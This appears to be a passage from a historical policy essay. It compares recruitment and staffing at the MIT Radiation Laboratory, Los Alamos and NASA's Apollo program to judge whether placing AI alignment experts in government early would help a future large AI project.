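Later the companies mainly turned prototypes into equipment that factories could mass-produce and soldiers could use. This went badly at first. By Alvarez's account, company engineers insisted on redesigning the laboratory's first airborne radar, and the result was so late and heavy that it never saw action. Loomis and a colleague, Rowan Gaither, responded by setting up a Transition Office. It brought a manufacturer's chief engineer and a few assistants into the laboratory while the design was still unsettled, so that they would think of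 the design as their own. Alvarez calls the arrangement a spectacular success, though it was first tried on his own invention, a radar for guiding pilots down in bad weather.

### How fast the laboratory grew

The table measures the growth of the staff and the first technical results from the date of the contract.

| Date | Time since the contract | Staff or result |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 1940 | 5 days | About two dozen recruits learn the laboratory's purpose |
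| November 11, 1940 | 17 days | First group meeting; about 20 scientists that month |
| Mid-December 1940 | 7 weeks | About 30 physicists at work |
| January 4, 1941 | 71 days | First echoes, with two antennas |
| January 10, 1941 | 77 days | First echoes with one antenna |
| March 10, 1941 | 136 days | First flight test |
| June 30, 1941 | 8 months | Navy's first production contract |
| End of 1942 | 26 months | More than 1,000 staff |
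| August 1945 | 58 months | 3,897 staff |

The figure for 1942 comes from Safekipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, a simplified encyclopedia article, and is only a rough guide. The laboratory's floor space also grew, from about 10,000 square feet at the start to 111,000 by early 1942. Of the 3,897 people at the peak, 1,189 were scientists and engineers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts the peak lower, at 3,500, but the American Institute of Physics' *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991* also gives almost 3,900.

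The first few rows matter most for the time premise. About thirty physicists were enough to show that microwave radar worked. The thousands who came later developed it into more than a hundred systems, helped bring them into production and helped the armed forces use them.

Fast recruitment let the laboratory detect its first radar echoes in ten weeks, but useful equipment took much longer. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy records that no item based on the new microwave work was delivered for operational use in 1941.

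### The government's own radar groups

The government already had radar experts. In 1922 Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, two civilian scientists working for the Navy, noticed that a wooden steamer on the Potomac disturbed their radio signals. In 1930 they found that aircraft did the same. Robert Page of the Naval Research Laboratory tested the first pulse radar against an aircraft in December 1934. The echoes were muddled but detectable. Four years later the Navy put a set on the battleship *New York*, and in October 1939 it ordered six sets from a manufacturer.

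The Army's Signal Corps had tried microwaves first. William Blair, who ran its laboratories in New Jersey, got echoes from nearby objects in the early 1930s but lacked a powerful enough source. In 1934 he reported that radio detection needed a new approach. His engineers turned to longer waves, and by May 1937 they could point searchlights at bombers in the dark. In November 1939 they demonstrated a set that detected bombers more than 100 miles away. A similar set began guarding the Panama Canal in October 1940, the month of the MIT contract.

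These groups had done a lot with very few people. The Naval Research Laboratory had five people on radar in April 1939 and eighteen in September 1940, when Britain had about 500 development engineers. Allison still judges that most of the sets the Navy had on order were at least as good as the British sets in use. The big gap was in airborne radar, which the Navy did not yet know how to build.

The armed forces left microwaves to outsiders mainly because they had more pressing work. Using microwaves looked highly speculative while there was no good source of power. The Army and Navy wanted their own engineers to get existing sets into the field, and eighteen people could hardly have done that and worked on microwaves too. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, had told Bush that the approach of war would force military laboratories to concentrate on procurement, leaving gaps in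 research for the NDRC to fill.

Alvarez's explanation is harsher. He thinks military secrecy kept radar from the real professionals in radio engineering and that the insiders failed to make it useful, and he cites Pearl Harbor as evidence. The complaint about secrecy is reasonable, but Pearl Harbor is a poor example because an Army radar in Hawaii detected the approaching Japanese planes and the officer who received the report dismissed it. By then the Navy had radar on its key ships and the Army had warning sets in the field, all from work begun in the 1930s.

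By 1945, most Allied radar used microwaves, but in the first months of the war American forces depended on radar that a few government scientists had started developing years before. Hiring in October 1940, however extensive, could not have replaced that work in time. This is decent evidence that placing experts in government early can help. The government laboratories expanded quickly once they had the money, to 600 people in the Navy's radar section and more than 3,000 in the Army's.

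### How much the magnetron explains

The Radiation Laboratory signed up its core staff in about a week, in peacetime, so the time premise cannot be true of government projects in general. Anyone who defends it has to explain why an AI project would be different.

AI alignment experts recruited into government might face a different kind of task from the physicists at MIT, who started with a working magnetron. Without it, the physicists would have faced the problem that had stopped Blair in 1934 and Loomis's committee in the summer of 1940. Several of them looked for better ways to generate microwaves, including McMillan, who spent his first months on this and, by his own account, invented nothing very useful. Newcomers can sometimes solve such a problem quickly, as Randall and Boot did when they developed the magnetron in about two months, but researchers in many other places were trying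 to improve the existing tubes without comparable success.

The British also sent experienced people with the magnetron. Edward Bowen, a British physicist (no relation to the admiral), had worked on airborne radar since the 1930s. He came with Tizard's mission and stayed at MIT as a liaison. British experience helped determine what the laboratory built first and what kind of scientist it hired. The laboratory therefore owed some of its speed to a British radar program that was already five years old.

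The lesson for alignment depends on how much is known when a government project starts. If researchers elsewhere have already found methods that work, the project could hire capable people and have them applying those methods within months, as DuBridge did with the magnetron. If alignment is still an open research problem, the closer parallel is the search for a transmitter, which took the Army, the Navy and the British most of a decade. In that case, the remedy might be to fund university research before the project starts, as the Admiralty did with Randall and Boot.

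## How Los Alamos persuaded scientists to join in 1943

The Radiation Laboratory, which worked on radar, hired its first physicists while the country was at peace, and most of them could leave their universities without much trouble. J. Robert Oppenheimer began hiring for Los Alamos two years later, after the Radiation Laboratory and other war projects had taken many of the people he wanted. He had to ask scientists to move without telling them where they were going or knowing how long they would be there.

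Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, had directed research on the design of the bomb since June 1942. He worked with a few theorists in California and relied on experimental teams at nine universities and institutes. *Manhattan District History*, the official account of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), records that by October the lack of a single site was seriously hampering the work, and the project's leaders decided to build one laboratory. General Groves chose Oppenheimer to run it, though nobody he consulted showed much enthusiasm, as he recalled in the memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025). According to OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*, a Department of Energy history, people also worried about Oppenheimer's left-wing politics, and about his lack of a Nobel Prize because several of the scientists under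 him would have one.

### Oppenheimer's first list

On November 9, Oppenheimer (1942) sent Groves a list of 44 people. He counted 29 as already working on his part of the program and wanted other employers to release the remaining 15 promptly. One of the 15 was James Lawson, whose switch had made the first single-antenna radar work. Oppenheimer put a 1 beside everyone he considered essential, including Emilio Segrè, who was not yet an American citizen.

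At the end of the month he told James Conant, who could ask other war laboratories to release people, that the job "will not be possible without personnel substantially greater than we now have available". The easiest people to recruit, according to *"Military Laboratory" Evolves into Academic Outpost* (Seidel, 1993), were a group at Princeton under Robert Wilson. They had been developing a device to separate uranium-235 until Ernest Lawrence, who had a competing method, closed their project. Wilson described them as "a research team without a problem", and they all signed up together.

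Nobody had told Henry Smyth, who ran the group, and he complained to Conant. From then on, Conant spoke to any department head or laboratory director likely to object before Oppenheimer approached the scientist. If the scientist hesitated, Conant or Groves wrote to tell him how important his sacrifice would be to the war effort.

Even so, many refused. In January 1943 Oppenheimer reported that of the men he had approached, only Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist who had gone to the radar laboratory, had agreed to come. He eventually got 15 of the 33 physicists he sought. John Van Vleck, who had helped with the bomb calculations the previous summer, stayed at Harvard even though Conant was its president. In November Oppenheimer had asked for the release of 15 people, but only five of them appear in the initial staff listed by Hawkins and colleagues. Enrico Fermi, whose release he had also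 requested then, came in 1944.

The laboratory could open because most of its core staff came from teams that already worked for Oppenheimer. They moved as groups from Berkeley, Stanford, Purdue, Minnesota and Wisconsin, and brought their apparatus. The Wisconsin group brought two electrostatic generators. Harvard lent its cyclotron, and Wilson's group went there to learn how to run it and take it apart. Without this equipment, work at Los Alamos would have started much later. Much of the speed came from moving people who already knew the problem, as it had at Chicago a year earlier.

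### What Oppenheimer could tell them

Oppenheimer's best argument for joining was the laboratory's purpose, which scientists could learn something about. Many still disliked the idea of "disappearing into the desert for an indeterminate period and under quasi-military auspices", as he put it in a recollection quoted in Atomic Archive's *Living at Los Alamos*. He thought excitement and patriotism eventually overcame this reluctance, because almost everyone knew the job would be part of history if it succeeded.

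Technicians and office workers had to accept an unknown job in an unknown place, and the scientists could not tell even their wives where they were going or why. Hawkins and colleagues say technical and administrative jobs were the hardest to fill. Junior scientists were also hard to recruit, because the laboratory needed many of them and security rules prevented its staff from going to universities to find them. In November 1943 it turned to Samuel Arnold, a dean at Brown University, and an official of the national register of scientists, who could visit campuses for it.

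Senior scientists were easier to find, because the laboratory needed only a few and its staff usually knew them already. Physicists who had followed the discovery of fission also needed little explanation of the project. Secrecy therefore seems to have hindered the recruitment of leading experts the least, and it was not their main objection to joining.

### The dispute over uniforms

Groves wanted a military laboratory staffed by scientists in uniform, and Oppenheimer had agreed. On January 30, 1943, Oppenheimer met Bacher, Isidor Rabi, Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Rabi was by then deputy director of the radar laboratory. Bacher asked Oppenheimer who would have final authority at Los Alamos, and recalled that "it took some time to get it out of him". Bacher and Rabi were horrified to learn that the scientists would be Army officers.

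They expected friction and poor morale, but they worried most that the whole laboratory would have to follow a military superior's order on a technical question, even if every scientist there thought it was wrong. Bacher and his Cornell colleague Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear theorist, had dealt with Army officers on radar work at MIT and thought a military regime would be too inflexible.

An incident at Los Alamos suggests that they had a point. Wilson recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *University Laboratories* that he noticed the power lines to the cyclotron building were too thin and told the lieutenant colonel in charge, who chose to fight him over it. As a civilian director, Oppenheimer could at least go over the colonel's head, and he had to write to Groves to get the wiring changed.

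Oppenheimer took the objections to Conant. If the Army insisted on these terms, he wrote, he would lose the men from MIT, and many others who planned to come would reconsider out of solidarity.

Los Alamos used the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) to persuade scientists to join. The letter, dated February 25, 1943, divided the laboratory's work into two periods. During the first, devoted to experimental studies, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis" under a contract with the University of California. During the second, when the staff would handle dangerous material and test large devices, the scientists and engineers would be commissioned officers. The second period would not start before January 1, 1944, and nobody hired as a civilian would have to accept a commission.

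Groves and Conant also divided authority on the site. Oppenheimer would run the scientific work and make sure the civilians followed the secrecy rules. An Army commander would be responsible for the soldiers, housing and guards, and would report separately to Groves. A Military Policy Committee chaired by Vannevar Bush would oversee them all. They let Oppenheimer show their letter to people he was trying to recruit, and he took it with him around the country.

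When Bacher accepted, he also submitted a resignation that would take effect the day the laboratory became military. Rabi would not leave the radar laboratory, but he served as a consultant. In *Oppenheimer and his staff arrive*, Seidel recounts that Rabi gave Oppenheimer a lot of advice that spring, including that he shouldn't head the theoretical division while directing the laboratory. Bacher told Oppenheimer the same, and Oppenheimer gave the post to Bethe.

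The laboratory never became military. Groves did not raise the subject again, and according to the official history, the difficulties he had expected with a civilian staff had not appeared. It is hard to know how much Bacher's resignation contributed, but because of it Groves knew in advance that he would lose the head of experimental physics if he put the scientists in uniform.

Rabi and Bacher could bargain because they had not yet joined the project and had important work to go back to. If they had been junior Army scientists since 1940, the Army could have ordered them to New Mexico in uniform. This complicates the influence premise, because people who were still deciding whether to come more than a year after the launch changed how the central laboratory was governed.

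Prospective recruits also influenced the rules on secrecy. The Army usually compartmentalized work, so that each person knew only what his own task required. Many of the people Oppenheimer wanted had seen this in other war research and strongly opposed it. He and the Army agreed on free discussion inside the laboratory in exchange for much tighter controls around it, which was one reason for choosing such a remote site. Staff could not travel far or see outside friends except on business or in an emergency, and from December 1943 censors read their mail.

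The bargaining had limits. Groves kept overall command, and he had promised civilian status for only ten months. Edward Condon, whom Oppenheimer had brought from Westinghouse as his deputy, resigned on April 26 after about a month. In a letter quoted in Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, Condon wrote that the rules limiting contact with the rest of the project left Oppenheimer trying to do the job with "three hands tied" behind his back. Groves did not change the rules to keep him.

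### From twenty scientists to two thousand staff

Planners first thought Los Alamos would need 30 scientists. By early 1943 Oppenheimer and two colleagues were planning for about 100, with a somewhat larger total staff. Oppenheimer reached Santa Fe on March 15, and the first contingent included only about 20 research scientists. The housing wasn't ready, so most of them stayed at guest ranches in the valley. He wrote out passes on ordinary stationery to get them past the guards.

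Work began within weeks. In *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi*, Oppenheimer (1943) explained that everyone would benefit from a long discussion because the background was so complicated and the Army had divided up the information so thoroughly. In April Robert Serber, a theorist from Oppenheimer's Berkeley group, lectured the newcomers on what was known. Using rough guesses for many of the quantities, he had calculated that a bomb would need about 15 kilograms of uranium-235 or 5 of plutonium. Both figures turned out to be about right, so the recruits had a fairly sound theory to start from.

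Los Alamos soon outgrew its plan for 100 scientists. In May a review committee recommended adding about 30 chemists and technicians to purify plutonium, and said that engineering the weapon would require doubling the project's personnel. The working population then doubled about every nine months on average, growing eightfold by the summer of 1945. Restricted Data (2013), a blog on nuclear history, uses a postwar personnel report to estimate a peak of a couple of thousand people at most. Dividing that peak by eight suggests that the laboratory had roughly 250 employees in its first months, including machinists and clerks.

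British scientists joined Los Alamos after Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 to work together more closely. Conant had wanted to keep them out, according to Restricted Data (2012), because he worried about secrecy and thought they had little to contribute. The first two, Otto Frisch and Ernest Titterton, arrived that December, nine months after Oppenheimer. The British mission eventually had 19 specialists, including seven experimental physicists, five theorists and five explosives experts. They worked in nearly every division.

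The British brought knowledge that the laboratory lacked. Most of its scientists were nuclear physicists with no experience of how fluids behave, and they needed it because explosives would squeeze the plutonium bomb hard enough to make metal flow. Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting consultant, showed them that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them is unstable. The designers had to allow for this in several parts of the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *Recruiting the Staff*, Rudolf Peierls joined Bethe's theorists in mid-1944 to replace Edward Teller, who had moved to hydrogen bomb research.

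The Army set up the Special Engineer Detachment, with about 300 places for the whole Manhattan Project, so that essential men could keep working after they were drafted. In November 1943, when junior scientists were extremely hard to find, the laboratory learned that it could have new graduates of an Army technical training program. By May 1945, 29 percent of the detachment's men at Los Alamos had college degrees, including a few doctorates.

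These soldiers had no chance to negotiate. Many civilians had their families with them, but the Army had no housing for enlisted men's wives and would not let the wives live nearby. The men had barracks duties on top of long hours in the laboratory. Youth and rank explain some of the difference, but Bacher could also wait for better terms because he was not already in the Army.

Los Alamos counts heavily against the time premise. Oppenheimer went from a list of names to a working laboratory in about five months, during a war, when nearly everyone he wanted was busy. Hiring began before the paperwork was finished. The University of California hired people under a letter of intent from January 1 and signed the full contract on April 20. The Army did not approve a salary scale until February 1944, so the laboratory hired people on the proposed one. This did some harm, because the laboratory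 could not have a system of promotion for the first year.

This speed depended on the president's decision to give the project the highest priority and on Conant's power to press other war laboratories to release people. Oppenheimer also needed enough good physicists more than particular ones, so he could fail to recruit over half of those he asked and still succeed. A project that depended on a few dozen specific people would do much worse if it recruited the same share.

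Some of the work had no existing experts. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that any existing group could have done much of the weapon's engineering, because the field was new. The people who succeeded came from physics, chemistry, and electrical and mechanical engineering. If much of the work of aligning very capable AI systems turned out to be similarly new, placing today's experts in government early would not supply the missing skill, though it might put people in a position to recognize it.

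### Starting work before clearance

From 1940 the government's civilian war research agencies required a security clearance for every employee. At Los Alamos an Army intelligence officer handled the clearances, and the official history calls the procedure slow and cumbersome, especially in the first months. Groves dealt with this by weighing the risk a person posed against what he could contribute to the bomb. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes his recollection that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

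In the summer of 1943 the laboratory introduced a system in which staff members vouched for one another's loyalty. In August, Groves told the Military Policy Committee that this was because many people essential to the project could not be properly cleared (Groves 1943, *MPC Minutes*). The system formalized what Oppenheimer had been doing since his first list, where he marked the people whom he, Lawrence or McMillan knew personally and offered this acquaintance as a reason to trust them.

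In February 1942 the Navy refused a clearance to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush reasoned that physicists had already worked out that a bomb might be possible, so a scientist left outside the project could talk about it freely, while one inside would be under observation and an oath of secrecy. If a bomb came close, Bush thought, it might be best to bring in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

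The strongest motive behind the selection premise is the fear that outside experts would leak. Bush shared that fear but concluded that the government should hire the experts. Hiring them works best when they can guess the secret anyway, as physicists could in 1942 and as AI researchers probably could with a large government project. It works less well for facts that nobody could guess, such as a worrying test result.

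Oppenheimer's own case is the best known. He had given money to causes supported by Communists, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had been party members. Groves knew this when he appointed him. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance from Bush's agency when he moved to Los Alamos to direct the secret laboratory there.

On June 29, 1943, Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Pash listed replacing him as an option, but recommended instead that Groves warn Oppenheimer that the government knew about his associations, and assign him two bodyguards who would also watch him. In mid-July, after visiting Los Alamos, Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer without delay, regardless of the information they had about him, because "he is absolutely essential to the project". By then Oppenheimer had been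 running the laboratory for four months.

These shortcuts harmed security, though it is hard to say how much of the harm better vetting would have prevented. Klaus Fuchs, a theorist who came with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, also helped pass secrets. Army counterintelligence did not learn of this spying until after the war, although it had put considerable effort into investigating Oppenheimer. A future project leader who knows this history might be less willing than Groves to let people start work before they are cleared.

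### The people whom the project shut out

In 1943 investigators found that employees of Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet consulate. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless jobs where it could watch them. In 1944 the Chicago laboratory dismissed several people after the FBI discovered their contacts with a Soviet agent. These dismissals are weak evidence about the selection premise, because the project had good reason to suspect spying and was not rejecting anyone's expertise.

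Leo Szilard, a more relevant case, was already at the Chicago laboratory when Groves took over. In an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves recalled Conant warning him to expect trouble because Szilard wanted scientists to run the project. Szilard resented Bush and Conant for not being nuclear physicists, Conant told him, and would resent a general even more.

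Groves treated Szilard differently from Oppenheimer. Szilard stayed in Chicago, where Army rules kept him away from much of the work. From June 1943, only a few named people could exchange information between Chicago and Los Alamos, and they could not discuss the weapon's design or compare production schedules. That August the Military Policy Committee decided to buy Szilard's patents for about $25,000, partly for security and partly for the scientists' morale. In July 1945, while Szilard was circulating a petition about the use of the bomb, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser to ask about a meeting the adviser and Szilard had planned in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* explains that Groves was looking for proof that Szilard had disclosed secrets.

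Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because the people who had the necessary facts about uranium-235 could not put them together. He was not a neutral judge, and his figure would be hard to check. But his case shows that someone can be on a project's staff and still have little access to what matters. The same could happen to an alignment expert who took a government post years in advance.

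This history weakens the selection premise more for some experts than for others. Groves accepted foreign nationals, former radicals and people without full clearance when he thought they would help finish the bomb. He had much less patience with a scientist who questioned how he ran the project. Groves would probably have accepted an alignment researcher whose methods made a system work, as he accepted Oppenheimer. A researcher who mainly argued for stopping a training run would have been closer to Szilard's position, and taking a government job early would not have changed what Groves wanted from him.

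## How NASA combined an existing staff with outsiders for Apollo

Unlike the Radiation Laboratory, which started with no staff, NASA had more than 17,000 employees when President Kennedy asked Congress on May 25, 1961, to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon within the decade. A few of them had been studying flights to the Moon for eighteen months. But most of the people who built Apollo, and several who ran it, joined the program later, and the great majority worked for contractors.

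The crash program is best dated from Kennedy's speech, which gave NASA the authority to proceed. NASA had announced Apollo to industry in July 1960 as a plan for flights around the Moon, but it had no assurance of money for human spaceflight beyond Mercury, its program to put one person in orbit. By the time of the speech, NASA already had an administrator who could hire, James Webb, who took over in February 1961. That August, Congress appropriated about $1.67 billion for NASA, 6 percent less than Kennedy wanted but 50 percent more than the January budget request (Rosholt, 1966, *An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963*).

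### The people already in government

NASA opened in October 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its core was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian research agency founded in 1915, which contributed about 8,000 employees. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, note that NACA did its research in its own laboratories and had little experience with large projects involving many organizations and big contracts. Of the roughly 5,000 scientific and engineering positions that NASA reclassified in 1961, 27 percent were in fluid and flight mechanics, but less than 3 percent were in the life sciences and space sciences combined.

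Robert Gilruth, a NACA engineer in Virginia, led the Space Task Group, which ran Mercury. *Personnel Growth*, a table of staff numbers, shows that the group grew from 45 people in October 1958 to 668 by the end of 1960. On May 5, 1961, less than three weeks before Kennedy's speech, the group sent Alan Shepard on the first American spaceflight, which lasted 15 minutes.

The group had also begun planning flights to the Moon. In November 1959 Robert Piland, one of Gilruth's engineers, started a study of a spacecraft to carry people around the Moon, according to NASA's history of its Houston center. By March 1960 the group had written ground rules for such a craft that closely resembled the later Apollo program and sent them to NASA's other research centers for comment. Early in 1961 a committee under George Low, another former NACA engineer, concluded that a landing was possible and described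 two ways of doing it, though NASA eventually chose a third.

This work probably made a landing easier for Kennedy to choose, because NASA could already tell him roughly what it would involve. Nobody who joined after the program began could have had that kind of influence. It did not depend on Gilruth being enthusiastic about a landing, since at this stage he preferred missions in Earth orbit, and many of his colleagues thought a landing might follow ten or fifteen years later.

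NASA got its rocket builders from the Army, which had employed Wernher von Braun and other German engineers since the end of the Second World War. In late 1958 NASA asked for about half of von Braun's division but didn't get it. A year later the Army agreed to give up the whole division, along with Saturn, the large rocket it was developing. The transfer took effect in 1960, and the staff of NASA's new Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, grew from 370 in June to 5,367 in December, a third of NASA's employees.

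The first Saturn flew successfully on October 27, 1961, five months after Kennedy's speech. A team recruited after the speech could not have designed and built a rocket that size in that time. The team that would develop the much larger Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, was already working together.

In 1958 von Braun was in the wrong agency, as Philip Abelson had been during the bomb project. But this time the government moved his whole team and its project to the agency that needed them.

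### The engineers from Avro Canada

In February 1959 the Canadian government canceled the Arrow, a supersonic fighter, and its maker, Avro Canada, dismissed most of its workforce. NASA's Space Task Group was short of engineers for Mercury and hired about 25 from Avro that spring. In June 1959 the group had about 225 scientists and engineers, so roughly one in nine came from Avro.

They soon had important jobs. James Chamberlin, who had led the technical design of the Arrow, became head of the group's engineering division. He then pushed for Gemini, a two-person spacecraft that would let NASA practice long flights and docking before Apollo, and became its first manager. John Hodge joined Piland's lunar study within months of arriving.

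The Avro engineers show how quickly a new program, in this case Mercury, can absorb experienced outsiders. They joined about six months after Mercury began. By the time Kennedy approved the Moon landing in May 1961, they had worked on spacecraft as government employees for two years, so for Apollo they belong with the existing staff. Counting them as late recruits would overstate how much Apollo supports the historical objection.

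They are not a clean example of early placement either. They came to Virginia because they had lost their jobs and Mercury had immediate work for them, not in anticipation of a Moon program. That work turned out to be good preparation for Apollo.

### How fast NASA and its contractors grew

NASA's total staff rose by 2,945 in 1961. That November, NASA announced a drive to recruit 2,000 more scientists and engineers, and in 1962 the staff grew by almost 6,700. The Space Task Group became the Manned Spacecraft Center and moved to Houston. By July 1962, 751 people had moved from Virginia and the center had hired another 689 in Houston, who worked in a dozen rented buildings while builders put up the permanent site.

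The table compares the center's growth with that of NASA as a whole and its contractors. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine 1982) gives the number of scientists and engineers whom contractors employed on NASA work and their share of the contractors' staff. The table's contractor totals are calculated from those two figures and are approximate.

| June of | Houston center and its predecessor: all staff | Of these, scientists and engineers | NASA: all staff | Of these, scientists and engineers | Contractors: all staff | Of these, scientists and engineers |
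|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 794 | 354 | 17,471 | 5,800 | 57,500 | 12,600 |
| 1962 | 1,786 | 799 | 23,686 | 8,200 | 116,000 | 25,000 |
| 1963 | 3,345 | 1,514 | 29,934 | 11,000 | 218,000 | 48,200 |

NASA's Houston center more than quadrupled its technical staff in the two years after Kennedy's speech, so at least three-quarters of its scientists and engineers in June 1963 had arrived since the speech. It did this in peacetime and mostly under civil service rules, which is strong evidence that government can hire quickly.

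NASA's contractors grew even faster than its own staff, which doubled between 1961 and June 1965 to about 34,000. By then, contractors had about 376,000 people on NASA work. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists and engineers added over those four years worked for contractors. These figures cover all of NASA's programs, including scientific satellites and aeronautics. The total of about 410,000 is close to the 400,000 people usually said to have worked on Apollo alone, so the Apollo number may be somewhat too high.

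In its first rush of hiring, NASA relied heavily on people who already had federal jobs. Of the scientists and engineers it hired in 1961–62, 40 percent came from elsewhere in the federal government, 32 percent from industry and 24 percent from colleges and universities, mostly as new graduates. Two years later, industry supplied 41 percent and the rest of the government 29 percent. The early reliance on federal employees gives some support to the weak conclusion, though NASA could evidently recruit from industry too.

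The rapid growth was hard on everyone. Dennis Fielder, an engineer at the center, recalled that it "was not easy to find out" what you were supposed to do. Piland sent a memo asking for fewer meetings. Senior recruits tended to go to the offices that managed each spacecraft, and younger ones to engineering and flight operations, where Gilruth's people could train them. Most of the Mercury staff moved straight to Apollo as their program wound down, leaving Gemini largely to Chamberlin and its contractors, so Apollo did not get the full benefit of what Gemini's engineers learned.

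### Pay limits and the choice to contract

NASA could hire ordinary engineers more easily than senior ones. In 1961 the highest salary on the regular civil service scale was $18,500 a year, and industry paid much more. NACA and NASA had lost more than 250 experienced people between 1955 and early 1960, although executives who left for industry typically gained only $1,000 to $3,000 a year.

The law that created NASA let its administrator fill 260 positions outside the normal civil service rules, with salaries of up to $19,000 a year, or up to $21,000 for ten of them. On NASA's first day, the government's chief auditor ruled that the 260 had to include the special positions NACA already held. Congress raised the limit to 290 in June 1960 to make room for von Braun's senior people, and to 425 in October 1961 for the Moon landing. When Webb asked for 750, the Bureau of the Budget refused.

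By June 1963 NASA had filled 411 of the special positions, 127 more than two years earlier. Its staff grew by about 12,500 over the same period, so it added roughly one special position for every hundred new employees. A 1962 pay reform helped by raising the top of the regular scale to $20,000 and removing the quota on senior positions for scientists and engineers. Starting in 1962, NASA used its own civil service examination for other technical jobs. It wrote much of the test and administered and graded it, which gave it unusual control over whom it hired.

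Contracts avoided most of these limits. A company could pay market salaries, recruit people who would not take a government job, and dismiss them when the work ended. Its employees did not count toward the staff ceiling that the Bureau of the Budget set for NASA. Webb told the budget director that NASA was using contracts for support work because it did not have enough staff of its own.

NASA also used contractors because Webb and his deputies did not want to duplicate factories and skills that industry already had, or to have thousands of permanent employees with nothing to do after Apollo. By fiscal year 1962, about 90 percent of NASA's spending went to outside contractors. But the pay limits and staff ceilings help explain why NASA contracted even for some of the engineering judgment that an agency would normally want to keep for itself.

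### The outsiders and when they came

The table lists the main outsiders by how long after Kennedy's speech they started.

| Who | What they supplied | Time after the speech |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Instrumentation Laboratory | Guidance and navigation | Under 3 months |
| Brainerd Holmes | Direction of human spaceflight | 5 months |
| North American Aviation | The main Apollo spacecraft | 6 months |
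| Joseph Shea | Systems engineering | 7 months |
| General Electric and Bellcomm | Test equipment, analysis and technical advice | 9 to 10 months |
| George Mueller | Direction of human spaceflight, after Holmes | 27 months |
| Samuel Phillips and his officers | Control of schedules, costs and design changes | From 31 months |

NASA chose the MIT laboratory in August 1961. Its director, Charles Stark Draper, had led the development of the guidance system for the Navy's Polaris missile, and even before Kennedy's speech, NASA had consulted the laboratory's engineers about flights to the Moon. Like the universities that worked on the bomb in 1941, the laboratory could start quickly because it already had a team with the right skills.

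The contract for the main spacecraft took longer because companies had to compete for it. North American had about 100 engineers working on its proposal. Max Faget, who had designed the Mercury capsule, chaired the board that judged the five bids, with help from about 190 reviewers, mostly from NASA. The bids scored between 6.4 and 6.9 out of 10. North American learned on November 28 that it had won the contract, worth $934 million, and soon signed up subcontractors such as Honeywell and Collins Radio. Boeing and Chrysler worked on the Saturn rockets, and Grumman joined in 1962 to build the lunar lander.

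John Paup, who managed the program at North American, later said that NASA's engineers understood spacecraft from building and flying Mercury, while the company had better experience of running a program as big as Apollo.

### Managers from industry and the Air Force

NASA also recruited much of its management from industry. Holmes, who took charge of human spaceflight in November 1961, came from RCA, where he had managed the construction of a radar network to warn of missile attacks. Shea, his deputy for systems engineering, came from Space Technology Laboratories, a company that did technical work on the Air Force's missiles. Systems engineering means making sure that the parts of a large machine work together when different groups design and build them. Apollo needed more of it than Mercury because it involved several NASA centers, new rockets and a new spacecraft.

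Holmes stayed less than two years. In 1962 he wanted more money for Gemini and Apollo, but Webb refused either to ask Congress for it or to take it from other programs. Holmes thought the Moon landing should come first, while Webb wanted a balanced space program. They took the dispute to Kennedy, who accepted Webb's position. In March 1963 Holmes told Congress that the refusal had delayed the two programs by four or five months, and in June NASA announced that he was returning to industry.

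In a foreword to Rosholt's book, Webb complained that the book gave too little recognition to how hard it had been to bring in senior executives and fit them into NASA. He first asked Ruben Mettler, the president of Space Technology Laboratories, to replace Holmes. Mettler turned him down and recommended George Mueller, one of the company's vice presidents. Mueller started in September 1963 and within weeks had changed how NASA would test the Saturn rockets.

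Mueller had worked on Minuteman, an Air Force missile, and wanted Apollo to use the same methods for controlling costs, schedules and design changes. He asked for Brigadier General Samuel Phillips, who had managed Minuteman. Phillips directed the Apollo program from 1964 to 1969 and brought about 20 officers with him to fill key positions. Mueller worried that staff at NASA's centers would resent the officers, so he invited Gilruth, von Braun and Kurt Debus, who ran the launch center in Florida, to stay at his house and talk over his plans.

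Phillips was new to NASA, but he was not an outside scientist in the sense used here, because the Air Force had employed him all along. NASA borrowed him under a 1959 agreement by which the Defense Department lent it officers for three years at a time. NASA had 77 of these officers at the end of 1960 and 323 at the end of 1966, and they did not count toward its staff ceiling. The armed forces lost many of them to industry afterward.

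The loans suggest that an expert working elsewhere in government can be useful to a new program, as long as someone at the top asks for him and his agency can release him. Phillips had gained the experience Mueller wanted by managing Minuteman, so he did not need to be at NASA beforehand.

### Bellcomm and General Electric

Bellcomm is the clearest case of NASA using a contract instead of hiring. NASA needed a group of systems engineers in Washington to advise Holmes. Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, told Levine that NASA had originally planned to use its own employees. When it had trouble recruiting people of the caliber it wanted and could not get enough positions for them, it asked the telephone company AT&T to set up an organization to provide them. Bellcomm started work in March 1962, never had more than about 200 people, and closed in 1972 after costing NASA about $91 million.

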